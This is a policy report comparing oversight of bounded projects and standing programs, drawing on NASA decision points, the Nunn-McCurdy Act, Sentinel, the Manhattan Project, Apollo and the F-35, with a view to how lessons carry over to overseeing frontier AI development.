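# Oversight of bounded projects and standing programs, and what carries over to frontier AI

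## What separates a bounded project from a standing program

Governments and companies organize large technical work in two broad ways. They set up a bounded project to produce one thing and then close it down. The Manhattan Project was to build an atomic bomb, and Apollo was to land people on the Moon. A standing program is an institution they expect to carry on, such as a national laboratory, an army or an agricultural research station, which has a mission but no planned end. Whoever pays for the work or bears its risks needs oversight, meaning some way to check on the work and to correct or stop it. Oversight is easier when the work is going to end. This difference now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because private companies build these models one after another and governments are still deciding how to oversee them.

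### Temporary does not mean short

Most practitioners learn the definition from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body for project managers, which describes a project as "a temporary endeavor undertaken to create a unique product, service, or result" (PMI, 2024). Other bodies are stricter. SEBoK's *Project (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, quotes a 2015 international standard under which a project has "defined start and finish criteria". *Program and Project Management* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes management rules for federal agencies, expects a defined scope, cost and completion date. PMI has since rewritten its definition around context and value, but it still describes projects as temporary. Jesse Fewell, who chaired the rewrite, discusses the change in The Project Management Podcast's *Inside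 PMBOK Guide 8*.

A temporary organization can last a long time. Research on the subject starts with *A theory of the temporary organization* (Lundin and Söderholm, 1995), which criticized mainstream theory for assuming that organizations are, or should be, permanent. It proposed four themes that distinguish temporary organizations: time, task, team and transition. *Temporary and permanent aspects of project organizing* (Nilsson Vestola, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds. A temporary organization works toward a deadline, while a permanent one follows a repeating calendar year. The temporary organization has one task or a few, and its members have other "homes" to go back to. It also exists to change something, so an observer can compare before with after, while a permanent organization aims at stable production.

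Of the four, time is the most useful to an overseer. Bakker, DeFillippi and colleagues (2016) argue in *Temporary Organizing* that an organization is temporary if the parties set its time limit at the outset, and permanent if it is open-ended. The limit can be an event rather than a date. A court jury, one of the examples in *Temporary organizations*, sits until it reaches a verdict or the judge discharges it, and everyone knows this when it is sworn in. Dalcher (2015), in *There is nothing so permanent as temporary*, quotes a definition by Johann Packendorff that adds a social element, a point at which the organization is "collectively expected to cease to exist".

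A **bounded project** is an effort set up to produce a stated result and then end. Its **endpoint** is the stated result or date at which it is finished. A **standing program** is an effort with a continuing mission and no planned end. It may still end, for example if a legislature abolishes a laboratory, but no one has planned or budgeted for that.

Endpoints can also drift. *The theory of temporary organization three decades later* (Sydow, Lundin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "project plasticity" for the ability of projects to change substantially while the people involved still see them as the same project. An overseer who wants to use an endpoint therefore needs a written record of its original wording.

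### Programs of projects, and routine operations

The word "program" is confusing here because PMI uses it for a group of related projects that one manager coordinates. Federal agencies use the term in different ways, as OMB once noted in guidance for an inventory of federal programs. *The path to better program management*, by Alan Balutis and Gazelle Hashemian (Nextgov, 2026), gives a clear example of PMI's sense. When the US National Weather Service modernized, the new radar network and the automated system for surface observations were separate projects. The modernization program combined these with new satellites, ocean buoys, office closures and a remade workforce.

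That modernization was a bounded project made of smaller ones, because it had an identifiable last piece. The Weather Service itself is a standing program. A series of projects is bounded if it has a last member, but if each project only prepares for the next, the series is a standing program, however strict the individual deadlines.

People inside such a series may not notice. Geraldi, Stjerne and Wenzel (2025), in *Projectification without projects?*, studied a financial firm that had adopted agile methods, in which stable teams work in short repeated cycles. The "temporal cliff" at the end of a project gave way to "continuous temporariness", a steady flow of work with brief planned pauses, in which staff constantly met deadlines but nothing ended.

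Routine operations, such as snowplowing, differ from both bounded projects and standing programs because they repeat the same output and require few decisions about direction. A standing program includes plenty of routine work, but it also chooses new work, as a laboratory does when it picks its next experiments. Its overseer has to judge those choices as well as the efficiency of the routine work.

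Swedish road upkeep shows how ongoing operations can look like projects. Public employees once did this work, but since the 1990s the state has contracted it out. The country now has 109 areas, each with a contract of four years plus two optional years. Each contract has a start, an end and a final inspection, as a project does. But the upkeep itself, as Nilsson Vestola and colleagues point out, cannot be completed, and the client even expects the roads to be slightly worse at the end of the contract than at the beginning.

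### Three hard cases

A particle accelerator might take ten years to build and then run for thirty. Construction is a bounded project because it ends when the beam works. Operation could be a bounded project or a standing program, depending on the original approval. If the approval names a final run, the whole forty-year effort is bounded despite its length. If it lets the machine run for as long as the physics seems worthwhile, operation is a standing program from the first day. The laboratory around the accelerator is almost certainly a standing program in either case, and will seek to build another one.

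The International Space Station is harder to classify because it has changed category. Its assembly, which began in 1998, had a definite result, but the research on board has none, and governments extended the station's life several times. Then in June 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a single-use vehicle to bring the station down around 2030 (Space Daily, *SpaceX won a NASA contract worth up to $843 million*, 2026). The contract makes that endpoint more believable than a date in a planning document would be. Still, only the station would end. Keeping people in low orbit looks like a standing program, with the station as one long project inside it. In October 2026 NASA asked companies to propose commercial replacement stations (KWBU, *NASA is decommissioning the ISS*, 2026), and the bidders are worried about schedule and budget (Aviation Week, *Concerns Loom Amid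 Space Station Successor Program Delay*). If the replacements run late, the case for keeping the old station in orbit will get stronger.

Warships are a clearer example of how the classification depends on the level under oversight. The US Navy commissioned its first Arleigh Burke-class destroyer in 1991, stopped ordering the class in 2005, and started again in 2010. Each ship is a bounded project with a contract, sea trials and a delivery, but a class with no final ship is a standing program. An overseer who looks only at ships could find every one of them on time and on budget and never ask whether the navy needs another. It therefore helps to specify which unit is under oversight before classifying it.

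### What an endpoint gives an overseer

An endpoint gives overseers a way to measure progress. Suppose a bridge has a budget of $100 million, and under the approved plan, or baseline, half the work should be done by now. The builders have done 40% of it and spent $55 million. At that rate the bridge will cost about $137 million, and the overseer knows this long before it opens. This calculation is possible because the finished bridge defines the total amount of work. A standing program has no such total. PMI uses the term "level of effort" for activity that yields no definitive end product, and measures it by the passage of time. By that measure, a laboratory is halfway through its year's work at the end of June, regardless of what it has discovered. Overseers of standing programs therefore have to use targets for a period, indicators, or comparisons with similar institutions. These are all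 more open to argument than whether a bridge is finished, and the program's own managers often help to choose them.

A bounded project also reaches a point where its result can be judged as a whole. PMI's *Projects and The Project Lifecycle* places a final inspection before the customer accepts the product, when the customer can still refuse it. A standing program never reaches such a point on its own, so someone has to schedule a periodic review. The reviewers then judge an institution with some work half finished and new work already under way, and it is much less clear what refusing it would mean.

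Perhaps the most valuable feature of a bounded project is that it ends without anyone having to decide to end it. When a tunnel opens, the digging stops without a vote, and anyone who wants a second tunnel must win approval for it. This protection is weaker when the endpoint is a result, because a late project continues until it delivers, and Bakker and colleagues note that actual durations can depart significantly from what the parties agreed. A standing program continues unless somebody stops it, and stopping it makes enemies. Legislatures can create a similar endpoint with a sunset clause, which ends a law, power or body on a set date unless they renew it. They can also grant money or authority for a short term to an institution that everyone expects to continue, which this report calls renewable consent.

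Finally, the people disperse when a project ends. In PMI's life cycle, managers close a project by releasing the team and closing the contracts. The people with the most to lose from a closure have the most reason to lobby against it, and after a bounded project many of them have already gone elsewhere. How fully they disperse depends on the parent organization. *Acting in Time* (2020), a study of strategic initiatives inside firms, describes temporary organizations as made to "die", mostly so that permanent ones can "survive". A surviving parent may well want another project.

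Staff and suppliers disperse when a bounded project ends, but in a standing program they stay. The usual substitutes for that dispersal are fixed terms for leaders, outside reviewers with no stake in the answer, and regular competition for contracts. Swedish road contracts give some idea of how much competition changes who does the work. Between 2012 and 2019, 56.5% of the contracts went to the company that already held them, and in rural areas a new winner often took on some of the old crew. Some contractors told the researchers they wanted longer contracts because their equipment took longer to pay off than a contract lasted. None of this proves that the incumbents were entrenched. Interviewees attributed the incumbents' success to better knowledge of the local roads, which helps in pricing a bid and is a legitimate reason to win one. But the scheduled end of a contract clearly does not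 disperse people the way the completion of a tunnel does.

### Three questions about accountability

Being accountable means having to answer to someone who can act on the answer. Most of what matters about any such arrangement is who answers to whom, when, and what happens if nobody acts.

The builder of the bridge answers to the client at agreed points during construction and again at handover, and if nobody does anything further, the contract runs out. In the United States, a 2016 law requires large federal agencies to review their portfolios of programs with OMB every year. Separately, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, publishes a list of high-risk areas every two years, and OMB must meet the agencies concerned. The list dates from 1990 and had 38 entries in February 2025. OMB's guidance contains no automatic consequence for a bad review, however, so if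 nobody acts, the program continues. In a commentary, Balutis and Hashemian, who are practitioners and not evaluators, say they think the government is still full of "runaway systems" almost a decade after OMB told agencies how to apply the law.

Bounded projects have their own gap in accountability, which begins after the endpoint. The project specialist Thomas Walenta commented on PMI's new definition of a project in Francisco Herrera's forum thread *Evolution of "Project" Definition*. He observed that a project's value mostly appears once people use what it delivered. By then the team has gone. Walenta asked who is accountable for that value if projects are supposed to deliver it. A permanent organization has to take over what the project built, such as a bridge.

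### How companies make and use frontier models

A frontier model is a very large neural network, in effect a set of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically. In the first and usually longest stage of training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the network on thousands of specialized chips, and the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, ratings by people or other models, and tasks whose results a computer can check, so that it follows instructions, uses software tools and refuses some dangerous requests. One round of initial training can produce the base for several models.

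The company's own staff usually get the model first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Employees use the model to write software, run experiments and help with AI research. Stix and colleagues cited a 2024 report that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. They also stressed how little outsiders know about internal use, and expected companies to use some of their most capable systems only internally, possibly permanently.

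If the company decides to release the model, it first tests it for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards. It then sells access through an app or an interface for other companies' software, or publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, and later releases updates. Researchers may be planning or training the next model while colleagues are still testing the current one. They also use the current model to write the training code and produce some of the training data for the next one.

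## Baselines, decision gates and cost-breach rules

NASA and the US Department of Defense run some of the world's most expensive bounded projects and oversee them in much the same way. Each agency divides a project into phases separated by decision gates, and work may not pass a gate until a named authority approves. Some AI developers now use decision gates for new models. At one of the early gates, the agency sets a baseline, which is the approved cost, schedule and performance against which it will later measure the project. If the project departs from the baseline by a set amount, a breach rule requires a report, a review or a stop. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) check the results every year.

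### NASA's key decision points

NASA splits a space project into formulation, which runs from the first concept to a preliminary design, and implementation, which covers building, launching and operating the spacecraft. NASA divides these into six phases, lettered A to F. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the latest annual assessment of the agency's major projects, describes what happens in each.

Before phase A, a review considers whether the mission is feasible. During phase A, the team produces a range of rough cost and schedule estimates and checks its proposed design approach against what the mission needs. In phase B, it finishes developing any new technology and completes the preliminary design. Next, at key decision point C, the most important gate, senior leaders decide whether and how the project goes ahead and set its cost and schedule baselines. Phase C covers detailed design and fabrication,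 phase D covers assembly, testing and launch, and phases E and F cover operations and closeout.

The officials who decide whether a project passes a gate all work for NASA. The agency's Associate Administrator decides for projects that cost more than $2 billion over their lives, and the head of the directorate that runs the mission decides for cheaper ones.

A NASA project manager works to a "management agreement", which includes reserves for unexpected problems. The agency's external commitment, the baseline, is larger because headquarters holds further reserves. If the manager has $900 million and the agency has committed to $1 billion, the project can go $100 million over the manager's budget before anyone outside NASA counts an overrun.

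NASA has two breach thresholds. If development cost is likely to grow by 15%, or a major milestone is likely to slip by six months, the agency must report to its House and Senate committees. If development cost exceeds the baseline by more than 30%, Congress must reauthorize the project and NASA must set a new baseline. Unless both happen within a set period, NASA must stop spending on the project.

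### The Pentagon's milestones

The Pentagon's traditional process for acquiring large weapons has three gates. After Milestone A, a program matures its technology and reduces risk. After Milestone B, it enters engineering and manufacturing development, when the serious design work and spending begin. Milestone C authorizes production. For the costliest programs, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment is usually the official who approves each milestone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

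The strictest rules apply to "major defense acquisition programs", broadly those that will spend more than $525 million on research and development or $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars. The Defense Department prepares a baseline for each program early in the program's life. It then sends Congress Selected Acquisition Reports on cost, schedule and performance every year, or every quarter if costs rise by 15% or a major milestone slips by six months.

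Congress has begun to change this system with a December 2025 law that overhauls the acquisition life cycle and moves toward managing weapons in portfolios, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). But the milestones remain, and a year later the Air Force was still working toward one for its new nuclear missile.

GAO's auditors work outside this process. They send questionnaires to project offices, visit sites, interview officials and compare current estimates with the baselines. They cannot stop a project, and agencies often leave their recommendations undone for years, but they can contradict the people in charge. In *Defense Acquisition Reform*, testimony to a House subcommittee, GAO's Shelby Oakley (2025) said the office's own analysis of the Columbia-class submarine had put likely cost overruns at more than six times the contractor's estimate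 and almost five times the Navy's.

### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

The Pentagon's breach rule dates from 1982 and is named after its sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy. It applies to unit cost, roughly what the program costs divided by the number of missiles, ships or aircraft it will buy. A breach can occur in either of two versions of this figure, one that includes development, procurement and related construction, and one that includes procurement alone.

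The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* defines two levels of breach by comparing costs with the original baseline and the current baseline, which is the latest approved revision. A significant breach is cost growth of at least 15% over the current baseline or at least 30% over the original. A critical breach is growth of at least 25% over the current baseline or at least 50% over the original. Officials calculate growth in constant dollars, so general inflation does not cause a breach.

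Suppose a missile had an original unit cost of $80 million, and the department has since raised the baseline to $100 million.

| Baseline | Significant breach from | Critical breach from |
|---|---|---|
| Current: $100 million | $115 million (15% over) | $125 million (25% over) |
| Original: $80 million | $104 million (30% over) | $120 million (50% over) |

At $118 million the missile is in significant breach. The threshold for a critical breach is $120 million, so at $121 million the breach is critical because the cost is 51% above the original baseline, even though it is only 21% above the current one, which alone would be a significant breach. Without the test against the original baseline, a program could avoid ever breaching by revising its current baseline upward every few years. The table also shows that a much-revised program has little room for further cost growth. This one has been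 in significant breach since $104 million, just 4% above its current baseline.

Program managers send a unit cost report every quarter to the acquisition executive of their service, who determines whether the cost has breached a threshold. If the service secretary agrees that it has, the U.S. Code's *Unit cost reports* gives the secretary 45 days from the end of the quarter to notify Congress. When the problem comes to light between quarterly reports, the 45 days run from the date of a special report on it.

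For a significant breach, the department must also send Congress a Selected Acquisition Report that explains the cost growth, names the officers responsible for controlling costs, and describes what they will do about it.

A critical breach is much more serious, because the law then presumes that the program will end. Under the U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* and the provision after it, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause of the growth. The secretary must also estimate the cost of finishing the program as it stands, of finishing it with reasonable changes to the requirements, and of buying an alternative. Then the secretary must terminate the program, unless Congress receives a written certification within 60 days of the date when the Selected Acquisition Report is due. The certification has to affirm five things:

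- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement;
- the Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation considers the new cost estimate reasonable;
- the program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management can control costs from now on.

The act also bars the department from committing research, procurement or military construction funds to a major contract under the program if the required report or certification does not reach Congress. The bar lifts only after Congress has had the documents for 30 days of continuous session.

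The U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold* requires the secretary, even after certifying a program, to restructure it to address the root cause of the cost growth, rescind its most recent milestone approval and hold regular reviews. Until the program wins a new approval, officials may not sign new contracts, exercise options or expand the scope of existing contracts. The official who decides on milestones can make exceptions, but must do so personally and only where necessary for the restructuring.

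The department can keep the milestone approval for a program that breached because the military decided to buy fewer units, provided the cut was not a response to rising costs or delays. This exception is sensible because the same development cost is spread over fewer units, so each looks more expensive even if nothing went wrong.

### Sentinel

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a silo-based nuclear missile that has been in service for half a century. It passed Milestone B in September 2020. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the program was in critical breach.

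The Pentagon finished its review in July. DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* reported that Sentinel met all five criteria and would continue. Under Secretary William LaPlante rescinded the Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program. The new estimate was $140.9 billion, up 81% from 2020, which implies an original figure of about $78 billion. Most of the growth was in the launch facilities and launch centers, and in converting them from Minuteman, rather than in the missile.

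The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the existing infrastructure, but its analysts found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade, so in spring 2025 officials decided to build new silos. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reports that the Air Force will build 450, one for each active Minuteman silo. Up to 120 may be on land that it does not yet own. The service has begun a second environmental analysis to supplement the one it finished in 2023.

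In February 2026 the Air Force expected a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year, according to Losey (2026) in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. New cost figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that approval was close but had not yet been given.

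Work on Sentinel continued after the program lost Milestone B. In September 2026 the program stacked a full inert missile upright for the first time, and Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, reports that the first flight is on track for 2027. That is earlier than the March 2028 date in GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), published in February, but would still be years later than originally planned. The Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III running through 2050, 14 years longer than it intended.

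According to GAO, when LaPlante rescinded the program's milestone approval, he also withdrew its baselines. The program has now gone more than two years without an approved baseline, so no one could declare another breach.

### NASA's record in 2026

In July 2026, NASA had 36 major projects, those with life-cycle costs above $250 million, and expected to spend at least $70 billion on them. GAO could measure only 18 of them against a baseline. Another 17 had no baseline yet because they had not reached key decision point C, and the Commercial Crew Program, which pays companies to fly astronauts, never set one.

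Only two of the 18 projects in development reported delays that year, of one month each, and three reported cost overruns, which totaled $501.4 million. One spacecraft, which studies the boundary of the solar system, launched three months early and $22.2 million under its development budget. Cumulative overruns across the 18 projects rose from $4.4 billion to nearly $4.7 billion, and cumulative delays rose from 13.1 years to 14.

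Orion, the capsule that carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, accounted for $261 million (52%) of the year's overruns and about $3.5 billion (73%) of the cumulative total. Nearly all the rest of the year's overruns came from an upgraded version of the Space Launch System, the rocket that launches Orion.

Orion has now flown, so next year's totals will exclude its $3.5 billion, and NASA's record will look far better even if no project has improved. GAO warns about this and notes that NASA was still reviewing the estimates for five of its six projects related to the Artemis Moon missions. One of them, a mobile launch tower, had reported no overrun, but GAO calculated that its contractor's costs could exceed what the baseline allowed by more than $100 million.

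The longer record is more encouraging. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that 30 of the 53 NASA projects that had finished or nearly finished development since 2009 stayed under the 15% threshold for reporting to Congress. Three Artemis projects caused almost half of all the overruns. NASA's breach problem lies mostly in a few very large human spaceflight projects, which it has the least freedom to cancel.

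### How common overruns are elsewhere

Sentinel and Orion look less unusual beside data on other large projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. It compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, both in constant prices. Nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects averaged 45%, bridges and tunnels 34%, and roads 20%. Estimates had not become more accurate over 70 years.

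The sample was not random, since it consisted of projects with usable records. The authors thought this made their figures too low, because badly run projects are less likely to keep or share good data. The average project cost around $350 million, so many were below the usual $1 billion threshold for a megaproject. Flyvbjerg's later database is much bigger, with more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 8.5% of these projects met their targets for both cost and time, and that only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

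Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the estimate. Because the errors were so one-sided, they concluded that promoters deliberately understate costs to get projects approved. Critics, notably Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object that projects often change in scope between the decision to build and the signing of contracts, so an early baseline makes honest growth look like deception. Whichever side is right, a breach may result from bad management since the baseline was set or from a baseline that was never realistic, and an overseer cannot tell which from the percentage overrun alone.

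Flyvbjerg's remedy is to give promoters as little control over the baseline as possible. Under reference class forecasting, the estimator looks up how similar finished projects turned out and adjusts the new estimate to match. If past rail lines ran 45% over budget on average, the estimator raises the initial budget for a new one to account for this.

### Do breach rules discipline projects?

The argument for breach rules is that managers will estimate honestly and control costs if they know a 25% overrun could kill their program. Some evidence supports this. Congress strengthened the Nunn-McCurdy rule in 2009 by adding the root-cause analysis and the tougher certification. The Congressional Research Service reports an average of about 5.7 breaches a year over the 13 years from 1997, and 2.4 a year over the decade from 2012.

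The drop is real, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to discipline. Managers can also avoid a breach by padding the baseline. Since 2016 the Pentagon has also had a faster "middle tier" route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and the Nunn-McCurdy rule does not cover programs on that route, even large ones. The rule also has no trigger for delays, so a program can slip for years without a breach if its unit cost holds. GAO's 2026 review of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years (reported in Army Times, 2026).

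Terminations are rare. The *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, cites a 2016 count of 37 programs that had breached since 2007, of which four (11%) were terminated through Nunn-McCurdy. That share somewhat understates the rule's force, because the 37 include significant breaches, which carry no threat of termination. If half of the programs had critical breaches, in line with the Pentagon's tally of 12 critical and 12 significant breaches in the decade from 2012, then about one in five of those programs was terminated. This estimate is rough, because the two counts cover different years and one counts programs while the other counts breaches. Still, on any reading, most programs with critical breaches continued, even though the law presumes termination.

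POGO calls the process "a simple box-checking exercise". It mainly objects that the Secretary of Defense, whose department wants the weapon, also decides whether the program should continue. The wording of the criteria helps the secretary, because an alternative counts only if it meets the military requirement at less cost, and the Pentagon writes the requirement. POGO also objects that the law applies too late. More than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 came after Milestone C, when a program was already in production and had spent its development money. The rule also excludes the cost of operating and supporting a weapon, which POGO puts at two-thirds or more of the lifetime total.

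POGO wants to require explicit approval from Congress for any program to continue after a critical breach. A program would then end unless Congress voted to save it, the reverse of the current default. NASA already has a similar rule for overruns of 30%, and its record does not suggest that the change would stop many flagship projects. Orion exceeded its development baseline of $6.8 billion by about half, and Congress kept funding it. A vote would at least put members on record, which certification by the secretary does not do.

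NASA does stop large projects, but mostly for reasons other than cost. In early 2026 it dropped the upgraded rocket and its launch tower from its plans and paused Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. GAO attributes these decisions to changes in the Artemis missions and to schedule trouble. No cost overrun had been reported for the tower, and no significant one for Gateway.

The best defense of Nunn-McCurdy is that a critical breach forces a restructuring that would not otherwise happen, so the law should not be judged by how many programs it terminates. Sentinel supports this. GAO, usually a severe critic, wrote that the breach gave the Air Force an opportunity to fix fundamental problems with its design tools, performance requirements and launch facilities. The switch to new silos came out of that process. The Air Force is unlikely to have reopened such a basic choice four years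 into development if the law had only required another report.

But the restructuring has taken more than two years, and nobody outside the program yet knows what the new design will cost. GAO made its praise conditional on the Air Force using the opportunity. The episode shows that a breach rule can force a serious second look at a project. It also suggests that the first look, which the same department carried out in 2020, was inadequate.

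### Baselines that come too early

Oakley's deeper objection in the testimony is that the Pentagon's baselines help cause the failures they are later used to measure. In what GAO calls linear development, officials fix cost, schedule and performance before the design work and before anyone has tested the critical technologies. Engineers then spend years building to requirements that may already be wrong. If they learn something that calls for a different design, adopting it means departing from the baseline, so they have a reason to keep the old one. The finished weapon can meet its specification and still be obsolete when it is delivered.

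Some of the evidence on overruns fits this account. A 2017 RAND study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, compared the Air Force programs with extreme cost growth to those with the lowest and found that the extreme cases had typically been approved at Milestone B too early. Sentinel's 2020 estimate depended on reusing old silos and other facilities that the Air Force later found it could not economically upgrade. As of February 2026, the program's software design was still not final. The subtitle of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) begins with the remedy, "Requiring Mature Technologies".

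One answer is to set the baseline later, as NASA does by comparison. Its projects are supposed to finish technology development and preliminary design before key decision point C. That may be partly why most of them keep cost growth under 15%. It cannot be the whole reason, given Orion, and a robotic science mission is also easier to estimate than 450 missile silos. The drawback of a later baseline is that the agency spends more money before anyone can hold it to a cost estimate.

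GAO would go further and replace linear development with the iterative development it has observed at successful companies. These companies first build a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers find worth having. They then repeatedly test it with users and improve it, dropping features that threaten the schedule. At intervals, managers judge whether the results so far are worth further investment, instead of measuring progress against a baseline fixed at the start.

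This advice warrants some caution. GAO chose its companies partly for their awards, rankings and financial success, then asked them how they worked, so its sample would miss companies that used the same methods and failed. The Pentagon's own attempt to move faster has not gone especially well either. Oakley told Congress that some middle-tier programs plan five years of rapid prototyping followed by five or more years of further development, and that the department had yet to show better results from its reforms.

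Iterative development also removes the fixed total of work against which an overseer can measure a bounded project's progress. Instead, someone repeatedly decides whether to pay for another round. Those decisions can be a stronger check than a baseline if the person making them is willing to refuse, but if that person always agrees, the project continues with no planned end.

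## Projects that become permanent programs

**Conversion** happens when a bounded project continues past its endpoint. The project keeps its staff, contracts and budget and becomes a standing program, often with oversight that suited a project. This can happen without anyone adopting a new method of development.

A project that runs late has not converted into a permanent program. Sentinel is years behind schedule, but the Air Force still has to deliver the missiles, and development is supposed to stop once it does. A planned successor is not a conversion either, because someone has to approve it on its own merits before it can start. One way to tell a successor from a conversion is to check which decision authorizes the work being done the day after the original project's endpoint. A successor has a new approval, while in a conversion people keep working under the old one even though its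 purpose is gone.

### The Manhattan Project in wartime

The Manhattan Project is the best-known project to become a permanent program, and advocates of a crash program for AI often take it as their model. Very few people oversaw it during the war. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt restricted policy on the bomb to himself and five others: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, answered to a committee that Bush chaired, with Conant as his alternate. The other members were a general and an admiral.

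Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The War Department took it from broad headings in its budget, such as "expediting production". In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to drop the matter. By February 1944 the sums had become too large to hide, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three leaders of the House about the bomb, and they briefed four senators that June. The legislators agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. Truman learned the details only in April 1945, after becoming president.

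The Manhattan Project had no baseline in the modern sense. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved plans that itemized about half a billion dollars of spending. The final bill was around $2 billion, and no outsider was in a position to ask why. The endpoint still imposed some discipline, since everyone in the inner circle knew what the money was supposed to produce and believed they were racing Germany, but it didn't help them decide what to do after they reached it.

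### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Manhattan Project reached its endpoint in the summer of 1945, when the Army tested a bomb in New Mexico in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Many of the scientists went back to their universities. But the reactors in Washington State went on producing plutonium, the Los Alamos laboratory went on building bombs, and in July 1946 the military exploded two of them at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. General Leslie Groves ran the project under its wartime arrangements for nearly 17 months after the bombing of Nagasaki.

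For much of that time, Congress argued about who should take over. The War Department supported a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill for civilian control. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over on January 1, 1947.

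The president appointed the five civilian commissioners with the Senate's consent. The first commissioners' terms all expired two years after the act became law, and later commissioners served staggered five-year terms. The commission had to report to Congress every January and July. Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and ordered the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The commission had to do this whether or not anyone asked, whereas during the war Stimson, Marshall and Bush had told a few legislators about the bomb when they needed help getting money through Congress.

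The act also required the president's express consent for the commission to develop or produce atomic weapons. The president had to renew that consent at least once a year, or the work had to stop.

Annual consent did very little to limit the number of weapons. Presidents kept giving it, and the stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. Those presidents wanted the weapons, so the growth does not prove that the clause failed. The clause did make one identifiable person responsible for each year's production, and Congress kept it when rewriting the act in 1954.

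The Joint Committee became one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. Its members served for years, had access to secrets and came to know the subject well, so few colleagues could challenge them. They also came to promote atomic energy, and often pressed the commission to build more and faster. The commission had a similar problem, because it was supposed to both regulate and encourage the nuclear power industry. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. The weapons work passed to other agencies, and Los Alamos is still a weapons laboratory.

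The Manhattan Project's conversion into a permanent program had faults, but it was done openly. Congress recognized that the project had become permanent, debated it for months and wrote a law for it. That debate happened largely because it was obvious after Hiroshima that the project had achieved its goal of building a bomb.

### Apollo ended, and NASA continued

President John F. Kennedy gave Apollo an unusually clear endpoint in May 1961, when he proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did this in July 1969. NASA then landed five more crews, so the work ran past Kennedy's endpoint, but only through a short series of missions with a planned last flight. NASA had decided in 1968 to stop making the Saturn V rocket. It canceled three planned landings in 1970 and flew the last mission in December 1972.

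Congress created NASA in 1958, before Apollo, and gave it a general mission in aeronautics and space, so the end of Apollo did not threaten the agency's existence. But NASA could not simply move Apollo's budget to its next project. In 1969 a group of senior officials led by Vice President Spiro Agnew laid out options including a space station, a reusable shuttle and a mission to Mars. President Richard Nixon approved only the shuttle, in January 1972. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in the mid-1970s, and most of the roughly 400,000 people who had worked for NASA and its contractors at the peak moved to other jobs.

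Apollo probably ended because few people wanted more of what it produced. The military always had a use for another bomb, but once American astronauts had won the race, another landing was worth much less to the politicians who were paying for it. The wording of the endpoint also made the program easier to end, because if Kennedy had promised "leadership in space", NASA could have argued in 1970 that the job was half done.

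### Block 4 of the F-35

A project's conversion into a permanent program is much harder to see when upgrades start before the original product is finished. Lockheed Martin's F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States is buying in three versions, began as a bounded project. Its 2001 baseline was $233 billion, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). After a critical cost breach, the Pentagon raised the baseline to nearly $396 billion in March 2012. The last phase of the original development ended in March 2024, more than a decade late.

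By then the Pentagon and Lockheed had been working for years on Block 4, a large package of new weapons, radar improvements, electronic warfare equipment and software. The same program office managed it with the same main contractor and under the same baseline, and development work on the F-35 continued after the original development ended.

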